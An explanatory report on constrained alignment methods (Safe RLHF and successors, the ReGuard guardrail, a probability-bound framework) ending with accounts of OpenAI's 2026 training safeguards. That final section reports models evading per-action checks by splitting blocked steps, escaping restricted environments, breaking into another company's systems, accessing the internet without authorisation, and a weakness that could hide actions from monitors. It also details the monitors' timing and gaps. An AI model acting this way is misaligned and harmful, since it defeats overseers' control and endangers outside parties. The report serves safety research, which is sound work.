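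Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that every reply to every prompt had to cost at most 0. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

(average cost) + *d* ≤ 0,

where *d* is a margin the designer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier then weighs cost against reward during training, as in the actor-critic methods with a cost limit.

A limit on the average cost is weaker here than in Safety Gym, because costs can be negative. If nine replies have a cost of −2 each and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8. The model meets the limit with *d* = 0, although one reply in ten is seriously harmful.

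### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the training set. On a separate set of test prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The model also became more helpful. In human evaluations, its Elo score, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean people would prefer the final model's reply to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

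The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality and worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This agrees with the results for robots, though only GPT-4 judged this comparison.

The method depends on the cost model, which makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test replies as safe or harmful. Dai and colleagues write that their method covers only single exchanges, not whole conversations, and that developers should also check prompts and replies at run time.

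Violations during training mattered less here than they do for a robot, because a harmful reply reached only the cost model and, in some cases, the crowdworkers who labelled it. An agent that runs commands during training doesn't have this protection.

### Later versions

Researchers have since tried to strengthen the constraint or simplify the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and develops a version that meets it with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two further successors. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, in which harmless replies can offset harmful ones. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on labelled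 examples.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses a similar training process for models that also interpret images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates its reply.

### A guardrail that predicts consequences

A guardrail is a constraining module that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. Most guardrails classify text as acceptable or unacceptable and block what they reject. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this is inadequate for agents, because the harm lies in an action's consequences and because doing nothing can also be dangerous. For example, if an agent driving a car refuses to steer, the car will hit an obstacle in its path.

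Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter that reads text. The designers first define a margin ℓ, which measures how far the world is from failure, such as a car's distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, or a shopping agent's budget minus the cost of the items in its cart. ReGuard then learns to score each action by the smallest margin that would follow if the system acted as safely as possible from then on. The training target has the same form as the one FAITH used for its humanoid robot, with the signs reversed.

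ReGuard allows the agent's action if the action scores above zero. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from its own recovery policy, which has learned to choose high-scoring actions. One small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, provides both the scores and the recovery policy, so ReGuard can protect other agents without access to their internal workings.

One of the shopping tests shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. The agent had a budget of $50 and a cart with seven items worth $469.89, and could remove at most five items before checkout. Without the guardrail, a Llama-3.1-8B agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It could remove two more of the remaining four items, which cost $16.99, $34.00, $101.99 and $209.99. Even the two cheapest cost $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer stay within budget.

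The third removal took the agent out of the safe set, even though it lowered the total. A filter that checked only the next state would have classified it as an improvement. The agent finished at $118.98, but would have finished at $31.46 if it had kept the $14.47 item and removed the three most expensive ones. ReGuard started with the same cart and finished at $40.94.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

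In the driving tests, a simulated car moved at constant speed past obstacles. At each step, a language model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let the recovery policies drive by themselves. In the table, the "exact filter" received the car's true position instead of text.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
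| Exact filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on the exact filter's verdicts | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Policy trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third and fourth rows show how much performance depends on the training signal. Both policies learned from verdicts on single actions, but only the exact filter's verdicts were reliable enough for a policy to learn to drive well. ReGuard did almost as well by learning from the outcomes of its own simulated drives. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is weaker evidence about current models, which may drive better.

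ReGuard's scores were too optimistic. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could still keep the car safe, but also 44% of those from which the policy could not. It therefore offers much less protection than the safe-set argument suggests.

Pandya and colleagues then tested guardrails on three Llama agents of different sizes. They compared ReGuard with a classifier based on Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail that can only flag and block. They retrained the classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, and a moving car can't stop instantly. With the classifier, the agents reached the goal no more often than they did without a guardrail. All three agents succeeded most often with ReGuard.

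Adding a recovery policy to the classifier helped little, even when that policy drove well by itself (third row of the table). The classifier checked only one step ahead, so it often handed over control when a collision was already unavoidable. A learned monitor and its backup policy therefore have to suit each other, as in Recovery RL.

The shopping tests used eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget in seven of them, and the three unprotected Llama models did so in four or five. Each cart accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate, so this is weak evidence for the method. GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable enough model can sometimes manage a familiar task without special safety training.

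In the last set of tests, ReGuard could only give spoken-style advice to a driver, played by another language model. It gave advice when the driver's intended action had a low safety score. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent.

| Driver | Success without and with advice | Failure without and with advice | Steps with advice |
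|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9%, 64.2% | 54.7%, 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4%, 41.6% | 67.8%, 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard only had to find persuasive words, because the exact filter supplied the direction in which the driver should steer. When it gave advice at every step, it raised the first driver's success rate to 84.9%, compared with 82.4% for the same language model without the safety training. The training made a larger difference with the stubborn driver, who succeeded in 53.3% of drives with the trained model and 42.9% with the untrained one, but almost half of the drives still failed. A constraining module that acts through a person can't force that person to follow its advice, even if its predictions are accurate.

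### A probability bound from labelled examples

ReGuard has no proven limit on its failure rate. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to provide such a limit with any kind of generator. The user sets a threshold, such as harmful replies in at most 1% of cases, and the system permits only actions whose estimated probability of harm is below it.

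In their language experiment, a small model wrote 16 possible replies to each prompt, and a classifier labelled each reply harmful or harmless. The system then estimated how likely a reply with each label was to be harmful, using a separate set of labelled examples that Kim and colleagues call internal test data. Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 of these examples harmless and 30 of them are actually harmful. A reply labelled harmless then has an estimated risk of 0.3%, so it passes at a threshold of 1% but not at 0.1%. If no reply passes, the system answers, "Sorry, I can't answer this question."

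The internal test data also influence the classifier's training, so the classifier may look more reliable on them than it is. A procedure called conservative testing corrects for this. Kim and colleagues prove that, with this correction and under certain mathematical conditions, the probability of a violation stays below the threshold. In their experiments, the measured rate of harmful replies never exceeded the threshold. At similar performance, the method was up to 3 times safer than earlier ones in the language task and up to 140 times safer in a Safety Gym navigation task.

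The guarantee depends on representative test prompts and correct labels. The estimate of 0.3% applies to new prompts only if they resemble the ones in the test set, and people who want harmful answers will look for prompts that don't. In the language experiment, the labels came from another cost model, not from people, so the bound limits how often that model would classify a reply as harmful. If that model made as many mistakes as the one in *Safe RLHF*, which misclassified about 14% of test replies, a bound of 1% would be weak evidence of how often people would find replies harmful.

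Strict thresholds also need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.01%, a developer needs about 30,000 independent examples without a single failure. Kim and colleagues prove a more general upper limit on the data required:

*N* ≤ *A* · α^(−*n*).

Here α is the accepted error rate of the safety classification, *n* is how many numbers describe each input, and *A* is a constant. Halving the error rate multiplies this limit by 16 if four numbers describe the input, and by about a million if 20 do. Describing text takes far more than 20 numbers. The actual requirement may be much lower than the limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

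The timing of training also matters for a system that learns by acting. In the Safety Gym task, the researchers first trained agents for 10 million steps, then used them to collect up to 10 million labelled examples. The guarantee covered none of those steps. In the language experiment, the generator stayed fixed while the classifier learned. If the generator had kept training against the classifier, it might have found the classifier's errors, as the Road Runner generator did with its blocker.

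### Premises that language models lack

The water-tank shield began with a rule that clearly defined a violation, but people agree much less about what counts as harmful text. In *Safe RLHF*, the crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was 66.53%, even with detailed guidelines and 14 defined categories. Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by defining failure through outcomes, which works for collisions and overspending. But their method also needs a number for how close the system is to failure, and nobody has a good measure of how close an answer is to being misleading or an agent is to breaching someone's privacy. ReGuard also has to be trained for one fixed rule, so a user with a different rule would need a new guardrail.

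A model of the environment is equally hard to obtain. Model predictive shielding relies on equations of motion, and ReGuard relies on a simulator that reliably shows whether an action led to harm. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks people give agents have no such simulator. Removing an item from a shopping cart has a predictable effect, but the effect of sending an email depends on who reads it and what they do next.

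Finally, there may be no safe action to fall back on. A chatbot can almost always refuse to answer, which is why Kim and colleagues could use a refusal as the default. But stopping an agent in the middle of a task can do damage. If it is moving a company's records from one database to another, for example, an interruption might leave some customers' records in neither. Engineers could prepare a safe way to undo that task, but a general-purpose agent takes on tasks that nobody has prepared for.

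### Safeguards for training runs in 2026

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks that involve running code and using software tools, so an unsafe action during training can affect things outside the training system. In 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of how it deals with this risk.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes found ways around its restrictions. Many safeguards judge one action at a time, and in one case the model got past an automated check by splitting a blocked step into parts that each looked harmless. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session until a user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations,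 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

The water-tank shield also checks one action at a time, but it tracks the relevant history and which states still allow a safe continuation. A filter that only checks for forbidden commands tracks neither. A monitor that checks the whole sequence has the history, but it must still predict from experience where the sequence will lead.

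In August, after a security incident involving agents under evaluation, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company then required for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

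This system can limit the damage from an action but usually can't prevent the action, because the run continues during the investigation. Up to an hour may pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which may be too late if harm develops quickly. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the earlier incident with the new monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems. In a separate incident in September, the monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

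Because monitoring detects problems only after they occur, OpenAI relies heavily on containment during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on the models' alignment to prevent harm. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular step. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

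Containment lets an agent make mistakes where they do little harm, as a simulator does for a robot. Unlike a robot in a simulator, a capable agent may find a flaw in the software that contains it and reach the real world. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models try to break out and fixes the flaws they find, though these tests can't show that no others remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
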